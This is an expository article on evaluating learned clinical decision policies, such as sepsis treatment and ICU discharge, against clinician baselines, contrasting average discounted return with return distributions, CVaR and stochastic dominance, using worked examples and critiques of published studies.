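# Comparing learned clinical decision policies with expert baselines by the distribution of discounted reward

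## Policies, discounted returns and the example of a wrongful discharge

A clinical decision policy is a rule that takes a patient's present condition and gives the next clinical action, such as a test, a dose, another night in intensive care or a discharge. Clinicians follow such rules, mostly unwritten. A computer derives a learned policy from hospital records or from practice in a simulator, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties which actions lead to good results later. Much of the clinical research concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs and doctors must keep adjusting fluids and drugs.

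Before a hospital lets a learned policy advise anyone, it needs to know how the policy compares with the clinicians who decide now. The expert baseline for this comparison can be clinicians' recorded decisions, a model that imitates those decisions, a written guideline, or clinicians' decisions on the same simulated cases. Researchers usually compare only the average discounted reward of each policy. Two policies with the same average can differ greatly in how their worst-off patients fare, so the choice of measure can determine which policy looks better.

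### States, actions, rewards and episodes

The usual mathematical framework is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Yu, Liu and Nemati, 2019) gives its standard form, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor. A state summarizes the patient at one moment. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the present state and action, so the present state must include whatever matters in the patient's history.

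Lejarza, Calvert and colleagues (2021) applied this framework to discharge decisions in *Optimal discharge of patients from intensive care*. They divided each intensive care stay into 12-hour periods and used a clustering algorithm to assign the measurements from each period to one of 400 health states. At the end of each period, the policy either keeps or discharges the patient. A patient who stays moves among the 400 states with probabilities estimated from patient records. A patient who leaves enters one of two end states, successful or unsuccessful discharge, and remains there. The team used costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. Each further period of care has a cost of 1, the discharge itself has a cost of 0, and an unsuccessful discharge has a penalty that they varied to see how the policy would respond.

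Other studies define the decisions, actions and rewards differently. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) models sepsis treatment as a choice every four hours among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses (vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure), with a reward only at the end of the stay. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) trains a language model to question a simulated patient. Each question reduces the reward by 0.03, and the episode ends when the model commits to a clinical action, which is scored from a table that Murphy and Saenz wrote. They describe the values in the table as design choices, not estimates of real outcomes, and the same caution applies to most clinical rewards.

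An episode is one patient's course from the first decision to the last. Its rewards add up to a single number, the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … + γ^(T−1)·r_(T−1)

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, T is the number of steps, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% of its original value. Murphy and Saenz use γ = 1, which leaves rewards undiscounted. In their scoring, an action worth 0.90 after three questions, which subtract 0.03 each, gives 0.90 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.81.

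A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the average discounted return over the patients it handles:

V(π) = E[G], with actions chosen by π

Yu and colleagues define value for a patient who starts in a given state. Averaging this value over the states in which patients arrive gives one number for the whole policy. Pei and colleagues aim to increase this average.

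The return distribution keeps what the average throws away. It gives, for every number x, the share of episodes whose return is x or less:

F(x) = Pr(G ≤ x), with actions chosen by π

Returns differ between patients even under a fixed policy, because patients arrive in different conditions and the same treatment works for some and fails for others. The value is one summary of F. Other summaries include a quantile, which is the return below which a stated share of episodes falls, and conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst stated share of episodes.

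### Three spreads that look alike on a plot

A shaded band or error bar around a policy's score can show the spread of returns across patients, the uncertainty of an estimated average, or the variation between training runs. These look the same when plotted, and papers do not always make clear which one is shown.

The spread of returns across patients is the return distribution. Its width depends on the policy and the patients, so a larger study measures it more accurately but does not make it narrower. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes this point with tolerance intervals, ranges that cover a stated share of outcomes, say 90%, with a stated confidence. With more data, a tolerance interval converges to the true range.

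A confidence interval for the average, by contrast, narrows as the number of patients grows. If s is the standard deviation of the returns and n the number of patients, the uncertainty of the average is roughly s/√n, which goes to zero as n grows. Many researchers get the interval by bootstrapping. They draw n patients at random from their own sample, allowing repeats, and take the average. They do this thousands of times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages. Pei and colleagues report that their policy beat an estimated clinician reference by 0.214, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. They resampled patients and held the trained models fixed, so the interval accounts for chance in which patients were in the test set but not for chance in training. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) also gives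 an interval for a difference in average policy value, from 10,000 resamples of a cohort of 6,928 patients, and neither paper's interval is a range of patient outcomes.

Variation between training runs arises before the policy is applied to any patient. Learning algorithms start from random numbers, and a different start or a different split of the data can produce a different policy. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues trained the same algorithm on the same sepsis records from several random starts. The resulting policies gave vasopressors in visibly different patterns, yet their estimated values were close together. A small spread in average value between runs therefore does not show that the runs learned the same treatment. The ± figures in Murphy and Saenz's main results give the spread over three training runs.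 The box plots of policy value in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) show the spread over 50 random divisions of the data into training and test sets, which a reader could easily mistake for the spread over patients.

Some procedures mix different kinds of variation. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes sepsis research from 2018 in which the team grouped patient states in 500 different ways, learned a policy from each grouping, and kept the policy with the highest 95% lower bound on its estimated value. That rule uses uncertainty about an average to choose among training runs. It is cautious about averages, but the spread across patients affects the choice only through the bound.

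In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) measure variation across training runs separately from variation across repeated episodes of one finished policy. They warn in a footnote that confidence intervals are unsuitable for measuring dispersion.

The wording can mislead as much as the plots do. Lejarza and colleagues resampled their test patients 2,000 times, averaged the costs in each resample, and used the 97.5th percentile of those averages as an upper bound for the learned policy. This bound was below the matching lower bound for clinicians, which they took to mean that the "worst-case realization" of their policy still outperformed the clinicians' best case. But the worst case here is the average cost over an unlucky sample of patients. Much of the bad luck of individual patients had already been lost before the resampling,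 because when the learned policy would have handled a patient differently, they estimated that patient's cost from 100 simulated futures.

*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) responds to critics of the AI Clinician, a learned policy for sepsis, by defending the patient model behind it. The paper reports a simulation of 1,000 batches of 2,500 patients under the clinicians' policy. Episodes lasted 14.51 time steps on average in the simulation (standard deviation 0.23) and 14.42 in the records (standard deviation 3.75). Episode length surely did not vary sixteen times less among simulated patients than among real ones, so the 0.23 looks like the standard deviation of batch averages rather than of individual episodes. The simulated death rate supports this reading, since its standard deviation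 of 0.86 percentage points around a mean of 22.47% is close to the 0.83 expected by chance between batches of that size. If so, the standard deviation across individual simulated patients was about 0.23 × √2,500, or 11.5 steps, three times that in the records. The distributions of episode length therefore probably differ substantially, even though their averages agree to within a tenth of a step.

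A study can estimate a policy's average return precisely and still reveal little about its worst patient. In an invented example, policy A gives 999 in every 1,000 patients a return of +1 and the other a return of −49. The average is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 1.58. Policy B has the same average and standard deviation, but half its patients have a return of 2.53 and half have −0.63. For either policy, the 95% interval for the average would typically run from about 0.92 to 0.98 in a study of 10,000 patients, and from 0.947 to 0.953 in a study of a million. A reader could calculate the standard deviation from the interval and the number of patients, but could not tell from these figures whether the worst patient's return was −0.63 or −49.

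The problem is worse with fewer patients. A study of 500 patients under policy A has about a 61% chance of containing no −49 at all. Every return is then +1, so the interval has zero width at +1 and misses the true average. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* reports a close parallel from a standard test problem, with training runs in place of patients. About 5% of runs ended very badly, and a sample of ten runs had roughly a 60% chance of including none of them. In the sample shown, four of the confidence intervals tested were too optimistic and did not contain the true average. Bootstrapping does not fix this, because it only resamples values already in the sample.

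### What counts as a wrongful discharge

A wrongful discharge is the ending of care for a patient who was not fit to leave. Monitors do not record fitness to leave, so the definition must include a criterion for judging it. Lejarza and colleagues call a discharge unsuccessful if the patient returns to intensive care or dies within a set number of days, typically 30, 60 or 90. This is easy to count, but it includes patients who left in good condition and fell ill again for some other reason. When they estimated the probability of an unsuccessful discharge from each health state, they also counted patients who had died in hospital before discharge. Otherwise, discharge would have looked safe in the states of the sickest patients, because these patients seldom live to be readmitted.

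A wrongful discharge is hard to evaluate, partly because it ends the episode. If a policy gives too little fluid, it can correct the error a few hours later, when it next chooses a treatment for the same patient. After a discharge there are no further actions, so a single final reward has to account for all the harm, and someone has to choose its size. Murphy and Saenz's simulations have the same structure, since committing to an action ends the questioning. In their diagnostic task, training on the final reward alone raised the average from 0.251 to 0.285 and reduced the number of questions from 2.5 to 1.8 per case, but the average for high-risk cases fell from 0.160 to 0.098. That fall illustrates a danger, but only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk, which is too few to estimate its size.

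The next difficulty is that the event may be rare, depending on the criterion. Lejarza and colleagues cite earlier modelling in which the risk of readmission was around 30%, which is not rare. A criterion that also required a clinician to judge the patient unfit on the day of leaving would count fewer cases. The remaining cases are serious. A review they cite found death rates as high as 40% among readmitted patients, against 3.6 to 8.4% among the others.

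Hospital records also tend to end before the harm appears, because patients die at home or in other institutions. If a database holds only readmissions, a patient who died at home a week after discharge looks the same as one who recovered. Following every patient for a fixed period helps, and the AI Clinician's developers chose 90-day survival as their reward because, they argued, it is what matters to patients. But follow-up cannot reveal the outcome of a discharge that never took place. If a learned policy would have sent a patient home two days before the clinicians did, the record shows only what happened to a patient who stayed. Off-policy evaluation estimates what would have happened after the earlier discharge.

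Lejarza and colleagues encountered this problem. Their main comparison used only patients whom clinicians had discharged alive. When they applied the learned policy to patients who had died in hospital, it recommended discharge for some who improved briefly and then deteriorated fast. When the policy recommended discharge, these patients' estimated risk of death was almost indistinguishable from that of patients who survived. Lejarza and colleagues suggested observing patients for a short period before acting on the policy's recommendation.

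### An invented example

In this invented example, each patient's episode has a single reward, given on the day of discharge. A correct discharge earns +1 and a wrongful one earns −P, where P is the penalty. Both are multiplied by 0.95^t, where t is the day of discharge. The learned policy discharges every patient on day 1 and is wrong for 1% of them. The expert discharges every patient on day 3 and is wrong for 0.2%.

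Set P at 10. A correct discharge by the learned policy then returns 0.95 × 1 and a wrongful one 0.95 × (−10). For the expert the multiplier is 0.95³, or about 0.857. Each return distribution has just two points:

| Policy | Day of discharge | Return if correct | Share of patients | Return if wrongful | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 1 | 0.95 | 99% | −9.5 | 1% |
| Expert | 3 | 0.857 | 99.8% | −8.57 | 0.2% |

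## The case for comparing averages

In the invented example, we get each policy's average by multiplying each return by its share of patients and adding the results. The learned policy averages 0.99 × 0.95 − 0.01 × 9.5 = 0.846, and the expert averages 0.998 × 0.8574 − 0.002 × 8.574 = 0.839. The learned policy has the higher average, although it wrongly discharges ten patients in every thousand and the expert only two.

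A defender of averages can accept this result. If the expert sent everyone home on day 1 instead of day 3, with no more errors than before, the expert's average would rise by 0.091. Eight more wrongful discharges per thousand would then lower it by 0.084. The average therefore includes the harm, since every wrongful discharge counts at the stated penalty. At that penalty, saving two days is worth slightly more than avoiding the extra wrongful discharges.

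### Expected utility

The argument for weighing harms this way comes from decision theory. A policy is a kind of lottery that gives each patient one of many possible courses, each with some probability. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about preferences between lotteries. As *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states it, expected utility (the average of a number attached to each outcome) can represent a person's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms.

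Completeness requires that the person can compare any two lotteries, if only to call them equally good. Transitivity rules out cycles of preference, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that no coherent goal can involve them. Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is as good as B. Independence requires that if A is better than B, it stays better when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third lottery.

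Critics who would judge a policy by its worst outcomes reject independence. Suppose one treatment gives every patient a return of 0.4, while another gives half of them 0 and half 1. Judged by the average of the worst half, the first treatment is better, with 0.4 against 0. Now add an equal number of patients who have a return of 1 under either treatment. The worst half still averages 0.4 under the first treatment, but under the second it now contains as many 1s as 0s and averages 0.5. Adding patients for whom the choice makes no difference has reversed the ranking. This can't happen when policies are compared by their overall averages, which is probably the best reason to keep the axiom.

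A critic who thinks that no number of saved days could make up for one wrongful discharge rejects the continuity axiom. That position is hard to maintain in a hospital because every discharge carries some risk, and a doctor who refused to trade any risk for saved days would never send anyone home. Still, the axioms exclude some views that people hold. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can encode a goal only if its parts are comparable and commensurable.

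The theorem also gives a utility for a patient's whole course, which need not be a sum of rewards. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) show that if preferences about the future do not depend on the past, utility is a reward at each step plus a multiple of the utility of whatever follows, and that the usual cumulative sum needs a stronger condition. So averaging returns is justified only if each episode's return equals its utility to the decision-maker. If a return of −20 is more than twice as bad as one of −10, the remedy is to replace the returns with values that reflect this and average those.

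Defenders of comparing averages tell anyone disturbed by the running example that the penalty was set too low. With P at 20, the expert averages 0.821 and the learned policy 0.751. They argue that someone who prefers the expert's record even at P = 10 evidently thinks a wrongful discharge is worse than that penalty implies, and should raise it. This is a good reply when the penalty was fixed beforehand, on grounds that clinicians and patients could inspect. It is much weaker when someone adjusts the penalty after an unwelcome result, because the comparison then only repeats a judgment they had already made.

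The argument is simplest when the reward measures only survival. With +1 for survival, −1 for death and no discounting, a policy under which a share m of patients die has an average return of 1 − 2m, so the policy with the higher average has fewer deaths. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* relies on this link, and describes its model as theoretically minimizing mortality because the reward depends on nothing else. A measure of the tail would be less useful here. If 20% of patients die under one policy and 15% under another, the worst 5% of episodes are all deaths under both, so their average return is −1 in each case.

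### Fewer patients for the same precision

Another argument for comparing averages is statistical precision. Among 1,000 patients, the average of the worst 5% of returns is based on 50 patients. If returns vary as much within that group as among all the patients, the standard error of the group's average is √20, or about 4.5, times that of the overall average.

Estimating from past records makes the shortage worse. Many off-policy methods multiply each recorded outcome by an importance weight, which is the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the clinicians' policy. Patients whose treatment differed from the new policy's get little or no weight. In its sepsis results, *Smart Imitator* reports the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted records that would carry about as much information. This is 37,915 for the clinicians'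 own policy but 860 for the best learned one, so the worst 5% of the learned policy's outcomes would be estimated from the equivalent of about 43 records.

However, this advantage depends on the rewards. When a rare, heavily penalized event contributes much of the average, as with the return of −49 in the earlier example, the average is hard to estimate for the same reason the tail is.

### From returns to death rates

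Most doctors can't readily interpret an average return of 10.7, so researchers began to translate returns into mortality. In *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017) used records of 17,898 patients with sepsis. The reward was +15 if a patient survived the hospital stay and −15 if not. They estimated the expected return after each recorded action, assuming clinicians carried on as usual. Then they sorted these estimates into bins and calculated the share in each bin that came from patients who died, which gave them a curve that maps expected return to mortality.

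Next they estimated the average return of two learned policies and read the corresponding mortality off the curve:

| Policy | Average return | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 9.87 | 13.9% |
| First learned policy | 10.16 | 12.8% |
| Second learned policy | 10.73 | 11.2% |

The figure for clinicians was close to the actual 13.7%, which supports the curve for clinicians' patients. The curve did not fall steadily at low returns, which Raghu and colleagues attributed to having few examples there. A second paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017), gave no mortality estimate and warned that its value estimates "may not be reliable". Its learned policy always chose a single action in a given state, so whenever a clinician had chosen a different one, the importance weight was zero and the estimate relied on a model's prediction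 instead.

The best-known comparison of this kind is the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, developed it on 17,083 admissions to one Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 others. Survival earned +100 and death −100, with γ = 0.99. In the test data, the median estimate of average return was 56.9 for clinicians and 84.5 for the learned policy. They too plotted mortality against the return of clinicians' treatments, grouped into 100 bins. Mortality fell as return rose, and they took this as a sign of good calibration.

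A rule of thumb in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* allows a check on those values. When the only reward comes at the end, the average is roughly

V ≈ γ^T × 100 × (1 − 2m)

where T is the average number of steps and m is mortality. If episodes in the test data lasted about 14.4 steps, as in the development data, the clinicians' 56.9 implies a mortality of 17%, close to the 16.4% who actually died in hospital. The learned policy's 84.5 implies a mortality of about 1%. It is very hard to believe that better doses of fluids and vasopressors would prevent more than nine in ten deaths from sepsis.

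*Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* describes one way an estimate can come out far too high. A policy of never treating critical patients would give almost no weight to the records of those who were treated and died, so most of the negative rewards would drop out of the estimate. In their 2019 reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues accept that this inflates the estimate for a policy of giving no drugs, but they deny that it explains their own result, since the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave. That answers the charge that it favours untreated patients, but does not make a mortality of 1% plausible. Komorowski and colleagues also describe the system as far from ready to direct treatment.

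Estimated reductions in mortality have nonetheless become part of the case for such systems. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to treatment recommendations, cites a potential fall in mortality from around 13% to around 5% with models like the AI Clinician.

### Two recent studies

Comparing averages is still common practice. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, trained a policy to choose a daily dose of glucocorticoids, steroid drugs that reduce inflammation, for up to seven days. They used data from 3,070 patients in MIMIC-IV, an intensive care database, and tested the policy on 372 patients from eICU, a database that covers many hospitals. The learning method penalizes actions that are rare in the records. They estimated average returns with fitted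 Q-evaluation, which fits a model to predict future reward under a given policy. The reliability of that model depends on the records used to fit it.

| Database | Learned policy (95% interval) | Clinicians (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 1.94 (1.91 to 1.96) | 1.84 (1.82 to 1.87) |
| eICU | 1.82 (1.78 to 1.85) | 1.71 (1.67 to 1.74) |

The learned policy also scored higher than the clinicians among mildly, moderately and severely ill patients, by 0.09 to 0.12 in each group. These gains are consistent, but the reported values are higher than the stated reward allows. That reward is +1 for survival and −1 for death, and a second version adds at most 0.15 a day for improvements in organ function and blood sugar. In MIMIC-IV, 38.6% of the patients died, so the final rewards average 0.614 − 0.386 = 0.23. Seven days at the maximum daily reward would add 1.05, so clinicians could average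 no more than about 1.28, but the table gives 1.84. Either the calculation used some other reward or the fitted model overestimates returns. If survival were the only reward, a gain of 0.10 would mean five fewer deaths per hundred patients, but that conversion isn't valid while the scale is in doubt.

Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the reward leaves out some harms of steroids, including secondary infections. This matters more to the expected-utility argument than the reward's scale does, because an average reward gives no weight to harms that the reward omits.

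Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, went on to estimate mortality. Their policy chooses among 18 combinations of air pressure, oxygen concentration and breath size during the first 48 hours on a ventilator. They developed it on 21,595 intensive care stays from eICU and tested it on 5,105 from MIMIC-IV. The reward combines survival with keeping oxygen saturation and blood pressure within target ranges. As in the 2017 sepsis work, they estimated the learned policy's mortality using a curve based on data from patients treated by clinicians. Estimated mortality was 12.1% for the learned policy against 14.3% for clinicians in eICU, and 29.1% against 30.6% in MIMIC-IV.

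The paper's description of the patients casts doubt on the eICU comparison. Of the 21,595 patients, 3,934 died (18.2%). The 14.3% given for clinicians is 3.9 percentage points lower, a larger gap than the 2.2-point improvement claimed for the learned policy. Liu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 12.07% to 12.13% for the learned policy, which is far too narrow to allow for an error of that size.

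### When the new policy fails differently

Even a curve that fits clinicians' patients perfectly may not hold for another policy. Patients with low expected returns are mostly sicker, and so die more often. The curve shows that expected return tracks this risk under clinicians' care, but not that a policy with a higher return would save lives. Zhang and colleagues and *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury* both present similar curves, with survival instead of mortality.

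With a mixed reward like the ventilator study's, a policy could raise its return by keeping oxygen saturation on target for more hours without saving any more lives. The clinicians' curve would still match that higher return to a lower mortality.

The running example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a researcher studies how average return varies with wrongful discharges among groups of the expert's patients, all of whom leave on day 3. If w is the share wrongly discharged, a group's average return is

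V = 0.8574 × (1 − 11w)

The learned policy's average, 0.8455 before rounding, corresponds on this scale to a wrongful discharge rate of 0.13%, which would make it safer than the expert, whose rate is 0.2%. Its true rate is 1%, nearly eight times the estimate. The formula is exact for the expert's patients but fails for the learned policy, which gets its return by discharging people early. The researcher has misread that reward for speed as a reward for safety.

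In published results, estimated average return and estimated mortality can also rank policies differently. In *Smart Imitator*'s sepsis comparison, the best learned policy has a higher average return than the clinicians (20.40 against 9.40) and lower estimated mortality (11.87% against 21.36%). But four other learned policies have lower average returns than the clinicians, between 0.83 and 7.44, and also lower estimated mortality, between 14.76% and 18.63%. If return is meant to represent survival, at least one of the two measures must rank these four policies wrongly against the clinicians.

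A defender of averages can drop the curve and still compare averages. The same off-policy methods can estimate mortality directly if the researcher sets the reward to 1 for a death and 0 for anything else, and does not discount. The average is then the estimated death rate. Scoring wrongful discharges in the same way gives their estimated rate, provided the records show which discharges were wrongful. Both estimates still depend on how well the records cover the actions the new policy would take, but they don't require the policy to fail in the same way as the clinicians.

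## The case for comparing whole distributions

The expected-utility argument for averages works only if returns match utilities, which is a strong assumption. Researchers pick the rewards, and a doctor, a hospital manager and a patient may each think a wrongful discharge is worse than the researchers' penalty implies. They can't tell from the averages alone which policy their own view would favour, but with the return distributions they can replace the returns with their own utilities and average those. Comparing distributions is therefore compatible with expected utility and lets readers use their own utilities.

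The drawback of comparing whole distributions is that they are harder to understand than single numbers, and harder still to rank. Statisticians have several tools for ranking them, but in the running example they give conflicting results.

### From quantiles to the average of the worst cases

When the penalty P is 10, the learned policy's cumulative distribution F(x) is 0 below −9.5, jumps to 0.01 at −9.5, and stays level until it jumps to 1 at 0.95. The expert's F(x) jumps to 0.002 at −8.57 and to 1 at 0.857.

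A quantile comes from reading F backwards. For a share u of patients,

q(u) = the smallest x for which F(x) ≥ u

The 5% quantile is higher for the learned policy (0.95) than for the expert (0.857), but it doesn't reflect the learned policy's wrongful discharges. These affect only 1% of its patients, so the 5% quantile falls among those who left safely and would be the same even if the penalty for a wrongful discharge were 10,000.

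Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes in everything below the mark. It is the average of the quantiles from 0 up to a chosen level α:

CVaR_α = (1/α) × ∫₀^α q(u) du

At α = 5%, the learned policy's quantile is −9.5 for the first 1% of patients and 0.95 for the next 4%, so

CVaR = (0.01 × (−9.5) + 0.04 × 0.95) / 0.05 = −1.14

The same calculation for the expert gives 0.48. Finance textbooks often define CVaR for losses, where the upper tail is the bad one, so their 95% level corresponds to the 5% level here.

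In 2000 the mathematicians R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published an equivalent formula that doesn't require the quantiles in advance. For rewards it becomes

CVaR_α = max over c of { c − (1/α) × E[max(c − G, 0)] }

Here c is a threshold, and max(c − G, 0) is the amount by which a patient's return falls short of it. The α-quantile is always one of the values of c that give the maximum. With c = 0.95, a wrongly discharged patient's return under the learned policy falls short by 10.45. This happens to one patient in a hundred, so the average shortfall is 0.1045. Dividing that by 0.05 and subtracting the result from 0.95 gives −1.14 again. The formula is useful because a learning algorithm can estimate the average shortfall from samples.

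| Measure, with P = 10 | Learned policy | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.846 | 0.839 |
| 5% quantile | 0.95 | 0.857 |
| 1% quantile | −9.5 | 0.857 |
| CVaR at 50% | 0.741 | 0.820 |
| CVaR at 5% | −1.14 | 0.48 |
| CVaR at 1% | −9.5 | −1.03 |

The learned policy does better on the average and the 5% quantile, and the expert does better on every other measure in the table. The quantiles are the least dependable of these measures for a rare harm, because the learned policy scores 0.95 at the 5% level but −9.5 at the 1% level.

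### When every cautious reader would agree

Stochastic dominance avoids choosing a level. Policy A dominates policy B to first order if

F_A(x) ≤ F_B(x) for every x

Policy A dominates policy B if, for every return x, the share of patients with returns at or below x is no larger under A than under B. Anyone who prefers higher returns will then find A at least as good as B. In the running example, neither policy dominates. The learned policy leaves 1% of patients at or below a return of −9, while the expert leaves none. At a return of 0.9, the learned policy's share is still 1%, but the expert's is 100%.

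Second-order dominance is easier to satisfy. It requires that

∫ F_A(t) dt ≤ ∫ F_B(t) dt, with both integrals running from −∞ to x, for every x

The integral of a policy's cumulative distribution function of returns up to x equals its average shortfall below x, the quantity in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR. Policy A's integral is no larger than policy B's at every x exactly when A's CVaR is at least as high as B's at every level up to 100%. Everyone who prefers higher returns and doesn't seek risk then weakly prefers A.

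With P at 10, the expert has the higher CVaR at every level up to about 92%, but the learned policy leads by 0.007 at 100%, where CVaR is simply the average. So neither policy has second-order dominance either. With P at 20, the expert has the higher CVaR at every level, including 100%, and therefore has second-order dominance. It still lacks first-order dominance, because a safe discharge on day 1 returns more than one on day 3, and a sufficiently risk-seeking decision-maker would accept the extra risk for that return.

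Dominance is the strongest result that a comparison of distributions can give, since it holds for people who disagree about utility, but it often doesn't hold. At P = 10 it fails by a small margin at one end, and a plot of CVaR against level would be much more informative than just stating that neither policy dominates.

### How an algorithm learns a return distribution

For a policy that takes many steps, an algorithm can build up the distribution one step at a time. The return splits into the first reward and everything after it:

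G = r₀ + γ·(r₁ + γ·r₂ + …) = r₀ + γ·G′

where G′ is the return counted from the next step. Write Z(s, a) for the random return of a patient in state s who receives action a, after which the policy chooses. Then

Z(s, a) has the same distribution as R(s, a) + γ·Z(S′, A′)

R(s, a) is the immediate reward, S′ is the patient's next state and A′ is the action the policy takes there. This is the distributional Bellman equation. Taking the average of both sides gives the ordinary Bellman equation, which most reinforcement learning uses. If the reward is a fixed number r, the equation can also be written for cumulative distributions:

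F(x | s, a) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) × π(a′ | s′) × F((x − r)/γ | s′, a′)

with the sum running over all next states and actions.

In the running example, the expert's return distribution can be worked out backwards from day 3, when 99.8% of patients have a return of +1 and 0.2% have −10. Keeping a patient in hospital gives zero reward, so counting from one day earlier multiplies each return by 0.95 and leaves the percentages unchanged. The returns are 0.95 and −9.5 counted from day 2, and 0.857 and −8.57 counted from day 0.

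A computer can't store an arbitrary distribution for every state and action, so categorical methods fix a grid of possible returns and learn the probability of each. *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning* (Böck, Malle and colleagues, 2022) uses 51 grid points between −100 and +100, spaced 4 apart. Suppose a patient is certain to survive, for a final reward of +100, and γ is 0.99. One step before the end, the return is 99, which lies between the grid points 96 and 100. The algorithm puts three quarters of the probability on 100 and a quarter on 96, which keeps the average at 99 but adds a spread that the true return doesn't have. After 40 such steps, the true return is exactly 66.9, while the stored distribution has a standard deviation of about 8. A finer grid reduces this added spread.

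Quantile methods do the reverse, fixing the probabilities and learning the returns. With N quantiles, the usual levels are 1/(2N), 3/(2N) and so on. The algorithm samples possible returns and adjusts each quantile after every sample. For the 5% quantile, a sample above the current value moves it up by a small step, and a sample below moves it down by a step 19 times as large. The quantile therefore settles where 5% of samples lie below it. With 200 quantiles, the lowest level is 0.25%, so the expert's wrongful discharges, at 0.2%, would be missing from the stored distribution.

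### What clinical studies did with the distribution

Böck and colleagues applied the categorical method to sepsis, using data from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of MIMIC-IV. They used one-hour time steps, compared with the AI Clinician's four-hour steps, and sorted the patients' measurements into 600 states. The policy chose among 25 dose combinations, as in Pei and colleagues' study, and the reward was the same as the AI Clinician's. They built a training simulator from 80% of the patients and a separate test simulator from the other 20%.

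The distributions they found for the clinicians' actions fell into a few shapes:

| Return distribution after the action | Share of clinicians' actions |
|---|---|
| Death more likely than not | under 0.05% |
| Strongly bimodal, with good and bad outcomes almost equally likely | about 0.3% |
| Mostly recovery, with a 5 to 20% chance of a bad outcome | about 96% |
| Recovery probability above 95% | about 0.2% |

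An average would not show directly that survival and death are about equally likely in the 0.3%, and a doctor would want to know that before acting. But the reward limits how much a doctor can learn from the shapes of the distributions. When every episode ends in +100 or −100, every return distribution has one group of survivors and one of deaths, and "bimodal" means only that the two groups are about the same size. Apart from the length of the episode, the distribution shows only the probability of death, which simpler methods also estimate.

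The word "superhuman" in the title refers to this comparison in the test simulator, where they ran 10,000 simulated patients under each policy:

| Definition of survival | Policy | Average return | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | Clinicians | 47.47 | 85.41% |
| 90 days | Learned policy | 50.83 | 88.76% |
| 28 days | Clinicians | 54.13 | 89.57% |
| 28 days | Learned policy | 53.94 | 87.08% |

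The abstract reports the gain of more than 3 percentage points at 90 days but omits that the learned policy does 2.5 points worse at 28 days. The 90-day gain is too large to be chance among 10,000 simulated patients, but it comes from one random division of the data. When Böck and colleagues repeated the training on ten divisions, the recovery rate in the test simulators fell to about the clinicians' level. In the training simulator, the learned policy saved 99.8% of patients, a higher rate than any real sepsis treatment achieves.

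Liventsev, Härmä and Petković (2021), in *Towards Effective Patient Simulators*, explain how this can happen in GYMIC, another sepsis simulator. Some treatments occur only a few times in the records and happened to succeed each time. The simulator then models them as certain cures, and a learning algorithm finds them. The tail of a return distribution from such a simulator is least reliable where the policy departs from common practice.

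Also, the policy in the table was a randomized version of the one the algorithm had learned. The learned policy always took the action with the highest expected return, and in simulation it sometimes cycled patients through the same states forever. For the test, Böck and colleagues used a version that took the best action half the time, the second-best a quarter of the time and so on, a way of choosing treatments that no hospital would use.

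The 28-day result closely resembles the running example. The two average returns are almost equal, yet 12.9% of patients die under the learned policy and 10.4% under the clinicians. The earlier rule of thumb linking average return to mortality gives estimated episode lengths of about 32 hours for the learned policy and 38 for the clinicians. If these estimates are right, shorter episodes offset the extra deaths in the average return. Böck and colleagues had the distributions that would have shown this, but they chose the policy by expected return and compared it by average return and recovery rate. They mention penalizing variance or risk but did not study either.

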